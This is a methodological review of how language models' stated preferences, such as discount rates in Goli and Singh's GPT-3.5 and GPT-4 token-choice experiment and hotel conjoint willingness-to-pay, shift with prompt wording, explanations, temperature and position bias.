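# How the preferences language models state change with the way they are asked

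## Preferences, trade-off questions and ways of asking a model

In the past few years, economists and market researchers have begun asking large language models the same trade-off questions they ask people, and treating the answers as preferences. One such question offers a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and 2,000 tokens in thirteen months, where tokens are an invented currency. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 questions of this kind with two sets of instructions. One set ended with "simply answer with (1) or (2)", and the other with "Think step by step, and explain your decision". The amounts and dates were the same, but over the whole experiment GPT-4 chose the larger, later reward about twice as often when it explained its decision first.

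A researcher measuring how patient GPT-4 is, or how patient it estimates people to be, now has two different numbers and no obvious reason to trust either. They differ because of the elicitation method, which is the whole procedure for getting an answer: the wording of the question, the replies it permits, how much reasoning it allows, and the rule for extracting a choice from the reply.

### From choices to preferences

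Conjoint analysis is a survey method from market research for estimating how much each attribute of a product matters to buyers. Researchers ask respondents to choose between options that differ in several attributes, then calculate the weights that best explain their choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models' choices of hotel rooms. They took seven attributes, including the view, floor, hotel club access and price, from a study of human guests in Hong Kong and used them to build 240 pairs of rooms. Each model chose between the paired rooms for a user by replying A or B.

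They then fitted a logit model, in which each attribute raises or lowers an option's value (its utility) and the option with the higher utility is more likely to be chosen. In GPT-4o's choices, club access added about 7.4 units of utility and each Hong Kong dollar on the price subtracted about 0.0055. Club access therefore offset a price increase of roughly 1,350 Hong Kong dollars, which is GPT-4o's implied willingness to pay for it. For the human guests, it was 437 Hong Kong dollars.

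The method is attractive because it infers the club's value from GPT-4o's choices, without asking the model to state it. The weights still depend on the description, however. When Reusens and colleagues cut a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, the value implied by another model's choices, those of Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 1,874 to 864 Hong Kong dollars. They suspect that models give more weight to whatever a prompt describes at greater length. They may be right, but the cut also removed information, and a club with no mention of breakfast is arguably worth less.

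The question about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens is a conjoint question with only two attributes, amount and delay. Economists call this an intertemporal choice, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives the usual case for it: the design separates the reward from the delay, and keeps effort and planning out of the picture. What researchers want from it is a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a delayed reward loses value. At a discount rate of $\delta$, a reward $r$ that arrives after $d$ months has a present value of

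$$\frac{r}{(1+\delta)^{d/12}}$$

With $\delta = 2$, or 200%, a dollar a year from now is worth 33 cents today. The rewards in the opening question are twelve months apart and equally good at $\delta = 1$, so anyone who takes the 1,000 tokens is discounting at more than 100% a year. The human studies that Goli and Singh used for comparison all found lower rates than that. A single answer gives only a bound on the rate, so researchers narrow it down by varying the amounts and delays and fitting a choice model that allows for some noise.

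Economists also distinguish stated preferences, which are what respondents say they would choose or value, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices in a concrete situation. For people, the two differ largely in their consequences. A hotel guest who chooses the more expensive room has to pay for it, while a survey respondent who names the same room does not. Conjoint answers are stated preferences.

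The distinction between stated and revealed preferences fits models imperfectly, because a model neither receives nor pays anything, whichever option it names. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gets stated preferences from abstract questions, which invite a general principle. It gets revealed preferences from concrete scenarios that avoid moral vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply the term "revealed preference" to a one-letter choice between two hypothetical investment portfolios. A survey researcher would call that choice a stated preference, so papers can use different terms for the same kind of answer.

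### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Token here has its technical meaning, a word or piece of a word, and has nothing to do with the currency above. From the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

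Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, which researchers can often set. The software draws the next token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Suppose the score for "2" is one point higher than the score for "1" and other tokens have almost no chance of being chosen. At temperature 1, the model answers "2" in about 73% of runs. The share rises to 88% at temperature 0.5, falls to 62% at temperature 2, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. One prompt therefore has a distribution of answers, and a single reply is one draw from it. Goli and Singh left the temperature at its default of 1 because they wanted this variation.

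Buchanan and Foster point out that the softmax is mathematically the same as the logit model that economists have fitted to human choices since the 1970s. Economists have to estimate people's utilities because they are hidden, but researchers can read the scores directly in open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. For closed models such as GPT-4o, Buchanan and Foster mostly asked the same question many times and counted the answers. This method is imprecise when the number of runs is small. If a model answers "2" in 30% of runs, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

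The match with economics is only formal, however, because a score attaches to the letter A or B, and the letter itself can affect the score. When Buchanan and Foster offered models the same portfolio as both A and B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B put nearly all of the probability on A. This is position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. Buchanan and Foster consider it economically harmless between identical options, since the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. But choices between options of nearly equal value are the ones that determine a discount rate or a willingness to pay, and position bias can decide those choices. Researchers commonly swap the order in half of the runs, as Goli and Singh did, so that the bias roughly cancels.

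A model may also assign some probability to replies that aren't permitted. Llama 3.1 70B assigned about a quarter to tokens other than A and B, so Buchanan and Foster had to restrict their estimates to those two letters.

Other researchers remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of stated and revealed preferences in models, does this and treats the resulting stable rankings as genuine propensities of the models. The rankings are repeatable, but zero temperature also discards information. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards an option gives the same answer as one that leans 99 to 1, and a small rewording could easily flip the near-tie. The setting is also not always available. Reusens and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family because those models do not accept a temperature of zero. Researchers who can choose the temperature can also test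 its effect. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), which uses models as stand-ins for customers in conjoint surveys, ran identical tasks at 0, 0.5 and 1.

### Reasoning in the prompt and reasoning in the model

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Goli and Singh took the technique from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who had found that it improves models' reasoning. In their version, which they named chain-of-thought conjoint, the model writes an explanation before it chooses. Standard conjoint omits the explanation. Since a model computes each token from all the text before it, it computes its final choice partly from the explanation.

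The explanation also makes the choice harder to extract, because the reply is a paragraph or more. Goli and Singh sent each explanation back to GPT and asked it to print the option it had selected. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has the model finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B" and reads off the letter. Both approaches add a step that standard conjoint does not need, and that step is also part of the elicitation method.

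Developers have since trained models to reason before answering without being asked to. Reasoning mode is the setting that turns this on, and it often has several levels. OpenAI's developer guide, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example, describes an effort setting whose values can range from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Chain-of-thought prompting only adds a sentence to the prompt, and it works on models without special training for it.

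When comparing studies, it is easy to confuse limits on a model's reply with limits on its reasoning. A model in reasoning mode that is told to reply with a single letter may still reason at length before giving it. Using the answer-only prompt of 2023 with such a model is therefore, in effect, a different elicitation method.

Experiments can also change the prompt's wording and the reasoning mode at the same time. *Incoherent Values?* pairs an answer-only prompt with reasoning switched off, and a prompt that invites reasoning with reasoning switched on, so a difference between the two conditions could come from the wording, the mode or both. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, compares reasoning models with conversational ones and separately tests the effect of asking for an explanation. It finds that asking for one also shifts choices.

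### What an answer could measure

Even with the procedure fixed, it is still unclear what GPT-4's answer of "(1)" measures. The prompts in this literature are designed to measure at least three things, and the same answer can be good evidence for one and useless for another.

Goli and Singh begin their instructions with "Assuming you are a survey participant", so they are asking the model what a human respondent would choose. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) goes further. Its most explicit prompt tells the model to act as a human prone to cognitive biases. Such answers should be tested against real people's choices, and a model that chooses more sensibly than people do fails that test.

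Buchanan and Foster study what a model tends to choose when its instructions leave a trade-off open. Human data cannot establish whether these choices are right or wrong, so they test whether the choices are consistent. In their experiment, the twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and they mostly ranked portfolios consistently. They were much less consistent in how strongly they preferred one portfolio to another. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to both of the others, the odds between the original two should have stayed the same, which would earn a score of 1, but the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92.

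A third possibility is that the model's answer is advice. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a user who has been offered money now or a different sum later asks, "What should I choose?" Good advice depends on who is asking. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of the pairs, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did so every time. This would be a glaring inconsistency if the answers expressed the models' own taste in hotels, but it is mostly good advice for a student on a tight budget. Reusens and colleagues fairly object, however, that even such a traveller might pay a little extra for free cancellation.

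A single study can have more than one target. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) set out to study models as economic agents in their own right, explicitly not as simulated people. Yet they asked each model to choose "for a user" between 100 dollars now and a larger sum later, and to write out its reasoning. The choices of sixteen models implied yearly interest rates between 3.8% and 11.4%. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain these rates, since fifteen models also took a test in which the prompt specified the user's interest rate, and they chose correctly at least 94% of the time.

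GPT-4's choices in Goli and Singh's survey imply discount rates above 100%, while Fish and colleagues found much lower rates. The comparison cannot show whether models have become more patient, because the studies differ in the role, the currency and the sums on offer as well as in the models. For a delay of one year, Fish and colleagues never offered more than 120 dollars against 100, and they fitted no rate above 20%. None of their models came near that ceiling, so the ceiling alone does not explain the low rates.

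Goli and Singh warn that direct elicitation, which treats a model's answers as measurements of preference, may mislead. Their warning covers both standard conjoint and chain-of-thought conjoint, because both use the answers this way, whether or not the model reasons first. The explanations brought GPT-4's choices closer to people's but did not close the gap, and the large shift between the two methods is part of Goli and Singh's case against relying on either. They prefer to use the written explanations as a source of hypotheses to test on human subjects.

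The warning also covers only the use of models as substitutes for human respondents. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2024. In a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, titled *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses*, Goli said that using models to elicit preferences "in place of human respondents could be misleading". A comparison with human discount rates cannot show whether the same answers describe GPT-4's own tendencies or the advice it would give.

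## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked the same question with and without an explanation

In 2023, Goli and Singh ran their experiment on two fixed versions of OpenAI's models, the March 1 version of GPT-3.5-turbo and the June 13 version of GPT-4. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down the first in September 2024 and scheduled the second to shut down on October 23, 2026, so an exact rerun is no longer possible through OpenAI's ordinary service. The journal offers Goli and Singh's replication files. The experiment is still worth examining in detail because the weak points of its design recur in later work.

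### The choices on offer

Every question set 1,000 tokens in one month against a larger number of tokens later. The smaller reward was never available at once. People often give extra weight to a reward they can have today, and Goli and Singh wanted to keep this present bias out of the measurement. The larger reward came 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months after the smaller one. (Their text leaves out the 18-month delay, but their table of amounts and their sample sizes include it.)

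To set the larger reward $r_2$, they took a yearly interest rate $i$ and compounded it over the delay of $d$ months:

$$r_2 = 1000\,(1+i)^{d/12}$$

They used seven interest rates. The amounts for four of the nine delays were:

| Yearly interest rate | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,004 | 1,024 | 1,050 | 1,157 |
| 10% | 1,007 | 1,048 | 1,100 | 1,331 |
| 25% | 1,018 | 1,118 | 1,250 | 1,953 |
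| 50% | 1,034 | 1,224 | 1,500 | 3,375 |
| 75% | 1,047 | 1,322 | 1,750 | 5,359 |
| 100% | 1,059 | 1,414 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 200% | 1,095 | 1,732 | 3,000 | 27,000 |

The formula is the discounting formula solved for the later reward, so the answers are easy to interpret. Someone who consistently discounts at 30% a year takes the later reward at interest rates of 50% and above and refuses it at 25% and below, whatever the delay. They would choose the later reward in four of the seven rows, or 57% of the questions. Anyone with a discount rate under 100% would choose it in at least the bottom two rows, or 29%.

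Goli and Singh combined nine delays with seven interest rates to make 63 questions, and asked them in 22 languages, from English and Mandarin to Estonian and Thai, for a total of 1,386 combinations, or cells. They collected 100 answers per cell from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 cost about 30 times as much to query, so they settled for 10 answers per cell with each method, or 13,860 answers per method. Ten answers give only a rough estimate for one cell, but the averages over many cells are fairly precise.

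A separate instance of GPT translated the prompts into languages other than English, so any comparison between languages is partly a comparison between translations. Goli and Singh had chosen tokens to avoid differences between currencies, but when they translated GPT-4's explanations back into English, "chip" was among the common words, which suggests that the tokens had become chips in some languages. To check whether the word "token" affected the results, they also ran the experiment in US dollars in English and in kroner in Danish, and the implied discount rates stayed above 100%.

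### Two prompts and two scripted replies

A chat model has no memory between requests, so the software sends it the whole conversation every time, including the model's earlier replies. A researcher can rewrite those replies before sending them.

Goli and Singh first told GPT to assume it was a survey participant paid in tokens and to wait for a question. GPT sometimes answered that it was ready, and sometimes that an AI language model has no preferences. They replaced its answer with one they had written, in which GPT accepts the role and promises, "I will choose either option (1) or (2)". They then asked the question about the two rewards. They reset the conversation after each choice so that no answer could affect the next.

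The scripted reply starts every conversation from the same point. It also means, as Goli and Singh acknowledge, that their results describe GPT's choices only when it has agreed to take part. This is reasonable for a study of simulated respondents, since surveys of people also cover only those who agree to answer. But the procedure discards the replies disclaiming any preferences, which would interest anyone studying the model itself.

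For chain-of-thought conjoint, they changed the end of the instructions and the scripted reply to match, and they needed another way to find out what GPT-4 had chosen:

| | Standard conjoint | Chain-of-thought conjoint |
|---|---|---|
| End of the instructions | Answer with (1) or (2); no need to explain | Think step by step and explain the decision |
| Scripted reply | Promises a choice | Promises an explanation and then a choice |
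| GPT's answer | An option number | Reasons, usually followed by a choice |
| Extracting the choice | Read the number | Ask GPT again to choose and print an option |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4 only |

When the explanation ends in a clear verdict, the second query only records that choice. An explanation can also compare both options and end by stating that the choice depends on how urgently the participant needs the tokens. GPT then picks an option only in response to the second query. Goli and Singh don't report how many explanations ended this way.

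With both methods, the options appeared in swapped order in half of the runs. This balances any bias towards the label "(1)" or towards whichever option comes first, but does not remove it. A model that always answered "(1)" would choose the later reward in 50% of cases at every interest rate. Position bias therefore pushes the share of later-reward choices towards 50%, and two methods that differ in position bias can produce different shares for that reason alone.

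This worry is realistic. In five experiments with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts large language models* found biases towards particular positions and labels, and asking for a justification changed their strength. The experiments used similarity judgments, so the effect may differ in size for choices about rewards.

### How often each model chose the later reward

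With standard conjoint, GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 16% of the time. When GPT-4 explained itself first, its share rose to 34.5%. This increase of 18.5 percentage points was about three times the gap between the two models on the same prompt. A researcher who compared GPT-4's answers with an explanation to GPT-3.5's answers without one would therefore have found GPT-4 more patient, although it was less patient than GPT-3.5 when neither model gave an explanation.

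The 16% share is close to one row in seven, roughly the result of accepting only the offers at 200% interest. The 34.5% share is slightly above the 29% for a consistent person who discounts at just under 100%, which is very impatient by human standards. These comparisons are crude because random errors also raise a low share. The fitted discount rates allow for such errors and show the same pattern.

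GPT-4 chose the later reward more often as the interest rate rose, both with and without an explanation, and the rise was steeper when it explained its decision first. This counts against the possibility that explaining first shifted its choices only by adding randomness. More random answers or a stronger position bias would have raised the share of later choices from 16% towards 50%, but would also have made those choices less sensitive to the interest rate.

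GPT-4's steeper curve when it explained itself could come mostly from the higher starting point, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 weighed the amounts more carefully. In a logit model, the same change in utility moves a share near 50% more than a share near zero. With no change in sensitivity, a small improvement in the offer moves a share of 34.5% about 1.7 times as far as a share of 16%.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found that written reasoning entrenched a bias towards the present in a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, so an explanation does not always lead to patience.

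### The ranking of languages

The results behind the averages differ widely between languages. With standard conjoint in Malay, GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 37.2% of the time and GPT-4 29% of the time. In Russian, the shares were 6.6% and 4.9%. Having GPT-4 explain first raised its share in most languages, but by different amounts.

For a company that hopes to replace a survey in many countries with a model, the ranking of languages matters more than the level of impatience. If GPT-4's answers overstated impatience by the same amount everywhere, the company could correct for it. Goli and Singh found that the ranking changed considerably with the model and with the method. With standard conjoint, Malay and Russian stayed at the two ends in both models, so only the languages between them changed places.

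Some of this reshuffling is probably due to chance. GPT-4 gave 630 answers per language with each method, so a share of 16% has a margin of error of at least three percentage points either way. Languages a few points apart could easily swap places in a rerun.

Goli and Singh were not surprised that the explanations changed the ranking. They treat the explanation as a kind of priming, and reflecting on a choice can change it in people too. They were more worried that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed on the same prompt. They seem to take the effect of the explanations a little too lightly. Priming may well be the cause, but a researcher who wants to know which country's consumers are more patient still has two rankings from GPT-4 and no reason within the experiment to prefer either.

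Both GPT models were, on average, more patient in languages such as German, where speakers can describe the future in the present tense ("it rains tomorrow"), than in languages such as English, which usually require a "will". GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about 23% of the time in the ten languages of the German type, and 2.8 percentage points less often in the other twelve. Some economists have argued that people who speak languages like German also save more and are more patient, though the evidence is disputed.

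Goli and Singh's standard error of 0.7 points understates the uncertainty in this difference, because they treated each of the 1,386 cells as separate evidence about grammar when there are only 22 languages. Their regressions imply that GPT-3.5's share typically varied by about 8 points from one language to another. With ten languages in one group and twelve in the other, a difference of three or four points could easily arise by chance. The evidence for a link with grammar is therefore only suggestive, at least for GPT-3.5.

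### Reward size and GPT-3.5

If the delay stays the same, any respondent, patient or impatient, should become more likely to choose the later reward as it grows. Goli and Singh call a model of noisy choice "proper" if it has this property. All the standard theories of discounting do, including those in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. GPT-4's choices fit this requirement, but GPT-3.5's did not, because its share of later choices stayed roughly flat as the interest rate rose from 5% to 200%.

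Goli and Singh confirmed this with a regression of GPT-3.5's choices on the difference between the two rewards. At first they found a slightly negative relationship, with GPT-3.5 choosing the later reward less often as the difference grew. But the largest rewards in the design come with the longest delays, so a tendency to avoid long delays would produce the same pattern. When they compared only questions in the same language and with the same delay, an extra 1,000 tokens changed the probability of choosing the later reward by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. At a delay of 36 months, raising the offer from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens would change that probability by a few percentage points.

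The regression could easily miss a response confined to short delays, because nearly 90% of the variation in rewards at a given delay comes from the 36-month questions, where the amounts are most spread out. The comparison by interest rate gives every delay equal weight, and it was also flat. Together, the two results are good evidence that GPT-3.5 did not trade off reward against delay in any recognisable way, and no discount rate can describe such choices. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between sooner and later sums still lacked the orderly pattern that discounting predicts, as did those of several reasoning models.

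Goli and Singh tested whether GPT-3.5 could compare the numbers at all by offering it a choice between 1,000 tokens and a larger sum on the same date. They used seven dates, seven larger sums between 1,041 and 7,376 tokens, and the same 22 languages, and collected 100 answers for each combination. GPT-3.5 chose the larger sum 74% of the time, and slightly more often as the difference between the sums grew.

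Goli and Singh conclude that GPT-3.5 had a lexicographic preference, meaning that it chose by one attribute and used the next only to break ties. In their account, the date came first, and the amount mattered only when the dates were equal.

A textbook lexicographic chooser, however, would always take the sooner reward and, when the dates were equal, the larger sum. GPT-3.5 did neither consistently, so Goli and Singh wrote a definition that allows for randomness. They call choices lexicographic if the amounts affect the probabilities when the dates are the same but not when they differ.

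GPT-3.5 meets this definition, but the definition sets no minimum for how much the amounts must matter when the dates are the same, and for GPT-3.5 they mattered very little. On the fitted line, the share choosing the larger sum was about 71% when the two sums were almost equal and only about 79% when one was more than seven times the other.

The definition also allows the length of the delay to affect the choice, whereas a textbook lexicographic chooser would consider only which date comes first. The length of the delay explains about 5% of the variance in GPT-3.5's individual choices, and the delay and interest rate together explain about 6%.

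### When a quarter of the easy answers are wrong

The question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens and 5,061 tokens on the same day. This involves no trade-off, so the 26% of answers that chose the smaller sum were errors rather than preferences.

Researchers put questions like this into human studies to catch people who are not paying attention. *Translating episodic future thinking manipulations for clinical use* included two, one of which offered a choice between nothing now and 100 dollars now. Eleven participants (6%) failed one of the two. *Waiting for it*, an online study of patience and the risk of anorexia, excluded 8 of 152 people from its analysis because they failed a check with choices such as 10 dollars today or 5 dollars in two weeks.

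These checks are easier than a choice between 1,000 and 1,041 tokens, which a hurried person might also get wrong. But according to the fitted line, GPT-3.5 still failed about a fifth of the time even when the difference was largest. The rule in *Waiting for it* would have excluded it from the sample.

GPT-3.5's error rate also affects how to interpret the main experiment. Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 chose the larger sum 74% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if 48% of its answers were correct and the other 52% were split equally between the two options regardless of the question's content. If 52% of its answers to the questions with different dates were also split this way, and the rest always favored the sooner reward, GPT-3.5 would still choose the later reward 26% of the time. In the experiment, it did so 22% of the time. Practically all of its apparently patient choices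 could therefore be errors rather than evidence of any willingness to wait.

Position bias could produce this kind of slip. A model that answered "(1)" in about half of the cases regardless of content, and correctly in the rest, would also score 74% once the order was balanced. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that the order of the options can lead models to choose a strictly inferior one, and it uses the models' answers to classify preferences between two options as robust, fragile or indifferent. Classifying GPT-3.5's choices this way would require separate results for each order, but Goli and Singh report averages over both.

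GPT-3.5's success in picking the larger sum depended much more on the language of the question than on how much larger the sum was. Language accounts for nearly 9% of the variance in the same-date answers, while the difference between the two sums accounts for 0.4%. The share of answers picking the larger sum in each language was typically about 13 points from the average, which probably put a few languages close to the 50% expected from guessing. Poor translations, or a weaker grasp of some languages, are much more likely explanations than a difference in preferences.

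That casts doubt on GPT-3.5's ranking of languages by patience. If GPT-3.5 answered more at random in one language, its share of later choices there would be closer to 50%, and it would look more patient. Malay may rank highest, at 37.2%, partly for this reason. One could test this by checking whether the languages with the most errors on the same-date questions also had the most later choices.

The arithmetic above is compatible with a lexicographic preference, since a firm rule of taking the sooner reward, plus many errors, would produce roughly the observed shares. But a rule that a model follows is not necessarily a preference. Goli and Singh describe the result both as a lexicographic preference and as an inability to trade off the two rewards reasonably, and these are different claims. A person who refuses to wait, however large the later reward, has an extreme preference, while one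 who can't do the arithmetic to tell whether the later reward is worth the wait may take the sooner one because it is simpler.

The same-date test cannot show whether GPT-3.5's indifference to the reward reflected a preference or an inability, because it only checks whether the model could compare amounts when nothing else differed. A better test would keep the delay but ask a question with a correct answer, as Fish and colleagues later did by stating the user's interest rate in the prompt. If GPT-3.5 had passed such a test, its indifference would have looked much more like a preference. On the available evidence, inability is the simpler explanation, given how often the model went wrong on the easier task.

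### What the comparison leaves open

Goli and Singh tried chain-of-thought conjoint only on GPT-4. They preferred to continue with the more advanced model because GPT-3.5's choices were unlike human ones. That is understandable given the cost, but GPT-3.5's choices had the most room to improve with an explanation. If GPT-3.5 had begun to respond to the amounts once it wrote out its reasons, that would have been strong evidence that its lexicographic pattern came from the answer-only format. Without that test, the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

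The same-date test has the opposite gap, because it covered only GPT-3.5. GPT-4's response to interest rates shows that the amounts affected its choices, but not how often it would have chosen the smaller of two sums on the same day. Without that error rate, we can't tell how many of the later choices in its 16% were mistakes, or whether the explanation reduced its errors, which is different from making it more patient.

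GPT-4's 18.5-point shift is the combined effect of different instructions, a different scripted reply, room to write and a second query. The written reasons could plausibly account for most of it, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. Having GPT-4 choose first and explain afterwards would have kept the request for reasons while removing their influence on the choice. Adding the second query to standard conjoint would have shown whether being asked again matters.

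Finally, both prompts told GPT to assume the role of a survey participant but gave no details about this person except payment in tokens. They left out age, income and country, apart from what the language of the question might suggest. Human respondents have real circumstances that affect how long they can wait. Writing an explanation gave GPT-4 an opportunity to invent such circumstances, for example by supposing that the participant had urgent bills or a good investment to make, so the two methods may have produced choices for different imagined people. Goli and Singh ran no version without the role, so the low share of later choices could reflect a poor guess about human patience or a tendency that GPT-4 would show in any role.

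## The discount rates estimated from GPT-4's choices

GPT-4 chose the later reward 16% of the time without an explanation and 34.5% of the time with one, but these shares depend partly on the offers it was given. If Goli and Singh had offered only interest rates of 100% and above, both shares would have been higher. To get a number they could compare with human studies, they fitted a model of noisy choice and used it to estimate a discount rate. They left GPT-3.5 out of this step because its choices hardly responded to the size of the reward.

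### The choice model

Call the smaller reward $r_1$, the larger one $r_2$, the delay between them $d$ months, and the yearly discount rate $\delta$. Valued at the date of the smaller reward, the two options are worth

$$V_1 = r_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_2 = \frac{r_2}{(1+\delta)^{d/12}}$$

Goli and Singh discount both rewards back to the present, but the extra month shrinks both values by the same proportion and cancels out. The probability of choosing the later reward is then

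$$P(\text{later}) = \frac{V_2^{1/\mu}}{V_1^{1/\mu}+V_2^{1/\mu}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the noise parameter, which measures how loosely choices follow differences in value. When $\mu$ is close to zero, the respondent almost always takes the more valuable option. As $\mu$ grows, the chance of choosing each option approaches 50%.

The odds of choosing later are $(V_2/V_1)^{1/\mu}$. Since the experiment set $r_2 = r_1(1+i)^{d/12}$, where $i$ is the interest rate on offer, the amounts drop out as well. Taking logarithms gives

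$$\ln\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{sooner})} = \frac{d}{12\mu}\,\ln\frac{1+i}{1+\delta}$$

When the interest rate equals the discount rate $\delta$, the right-hand side is zero and the choice model gives each option a 50% probability, whatever the delay or the noise. So $\delta$ is the interest rate at which the respondent is indifferent. At any other interest rate, a longer delay moves the probabilities further from 50%.

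The table gives the calculation for a choice between 1,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens twelve months later, where $i = 1$ and $d/12 = 1$, at three discount rates. In languages such as German, a rate of 1.83 is typical of GPT-4 without an explanation, and 1.29 is typical with one. The third rate, 0.28, is an estimate for Danish adults. The noise levels are only illustrations, because Goli and Singh report the discount rates but not $\mu$.

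| Discount rate $\delta$ | Value of the 2,000 tokens | Chooses later, $\mu=0.1$ | Chooses later, $\mu=0.25$ | Chooses later, $\mu=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.83 | 707 | 3% | 20% | 41% |
| 1.29 | 873 | 20% | 37% | 47% |
| 0.28 | 1,563 | 99% | 86% | 61% |

At discount rates of 1.83 and 1.29, the later reward is worth less than the 1,000 tokens, so both respondents usually refuse it. At the Danish rate, it is worth far more. The table shows a share of 20% for both the less patient respondent with more noise and the more patient respondent with less noise, so one question cannot identify both the discount rate and the noise.

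Many questions can, if the choice model is right. For each candidate pair of $\delta$ and $\mu$, the model assigns a probability $P_k$ to choosing later in answer $k$. Writing $y_k = 1$ if GPT-4 chose later and 0 if it chose sooner, the log-likelihood is

$$\ln L(\delta,\mu) = \sum_k \big[\,y_k \ln P_k + (1-y_k)\ln(1-P_k)\,\big]$$

Goli and Singh took the pair that makes this sum largest, first for each of the 22 languages and then for two pools of languages. One pool holds the ten languages with weak grammatical marking of the future, such as German, and the other holds the twelve with strong marking, such as English. These are the 95% confidence intervals for $\delta$:

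| | Weak marking of the future | Strong marking of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conjoint | 1.715 to 1.948 | 1.948 to 2.210 |
| Chain-of-thought conjoint | 1.206 to 1.367 | 1.301 to 1.470 |

Having GPT-4 explain first lowered the midpoint by about 0.54 in the weak-marking languages and 0.69 in the others. The estimate was above 1 in every language with standard conjoint, and still above 1 in many with explanations.

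The explanations brought GPT-4 closer to human patience, but how much closer depends on the measure. Its discount rate fell from 1.83 to 1.29, about a third of the way to the Danish rate of 0.28. The present value of 1,000 tokens received a year later rose from 353 to 437 tokens, only a fifth of the way to the 781 tokens they would be worth at the Danish rate.

### Human discount rates

Goli and Singh's check in dollars and kroner gives the fairest comparison with people, because nobody has measured how people discount GPT's imaginary tokens. GPT-4's estimated discount rate was 1.188 in dollars (standard error 0.018), which they compare with human rates of 0.04 to 0.30 from studies in dollars. In kroner it was 1.287 (standard error 0.114), which they compare with rates of 0.28 and 0.252 from two studies in Denmark. GPT-4's rate was about 4 times the highest human rate in dollars and about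 4.6 times the highest in kroner.

The paper does not make clear which prompt produced the two currency estimates. They appear in a footnote to a sentence about standard conjoint, which suggests the answer-only prompt, but they are close to the rates GPT-4 gave for tokens when it explained its choices. If they come from standard conjoint, replacing tokens with money may have lowered the rate about as much as asking for an explanation did, but if they come from chain-of-thought conjoint, the change made little difference. This ambiguity matters because the check was meant to show that the word "token" did not distort the estimates.

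The Danish figure of 0.28 comes from an experiment similar to Goli and Singh's. In Harrison, Lau and Williams's *Estimating Individual Discount Rates in Denmark* (2001), 268 adults chose between 3,000 kroner in one month and a larger sum 6, 12, 24 or 36 months after that. One person in each session received real money according to one of their choices.

Two differences between the Danish experiment and GPT-4's task would tend to produce lower rates for people. The Danish answer sheets printed the yearly interest rate beside every pair of sums, while GPT-4 saw only the amounts and dates. Harrison and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment in which this information substantially reduced both the measured rates and their variation. The Danish offers also stopped at an effective rate of about 60% a year, so the experiment could detect rates above that but not measure them.

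Access to credit also complicates the discount rates estimated from people's choices. Suppose someone would demand 30% interest to wait but can borrow at 14%. As Harrison and colleagues point out, this person should accept any offer above 14%, borrow to spend now, and repay the loan when the experimenter pays. The choices would then reflect the borrowing rate more than the person's patience. Goli and Singh's prompt mentions neither a loan nor a savings account, so it's unclear whether GPT-4 should have behaved as if it had access to either.

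The human benchmark has also varied with the method of analysis. The 2001 working paper put the average at 41%, while Goli and Singh cite 28% for the version published a year later. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) measured Danes' attitudes to risk along with their patience, which gave significantly lower discount rates than earlier studies had found. A later Danish study by Andersen, Lau and Harrison found an average of 9%. Even the lowest bound in GPT-4's four intervals is about three times the highest of these averages.

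Attitudes to risk matter here because they usually indicate curved utility, meaning that a second thousand kroner adds less satisfaction than the first. Goli and Singh's choice model assumes no curvature, so it treats 2,000 tokens as exactly twice as good as 1,000. If value instead grew with the square root of the amount, the same choices would imply discount rates of 68% and 51% rather than 183% and 129%. The experiment cannot rule this out, because a power curve of this kind fits the choices exactly as well.

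The same correction would lower the Danish discount rate from 28% to 13%, so GPT-4 would still look much less patient than people. The comparison is wrong only when a researcher corrects the human rate but not GPT-4's.

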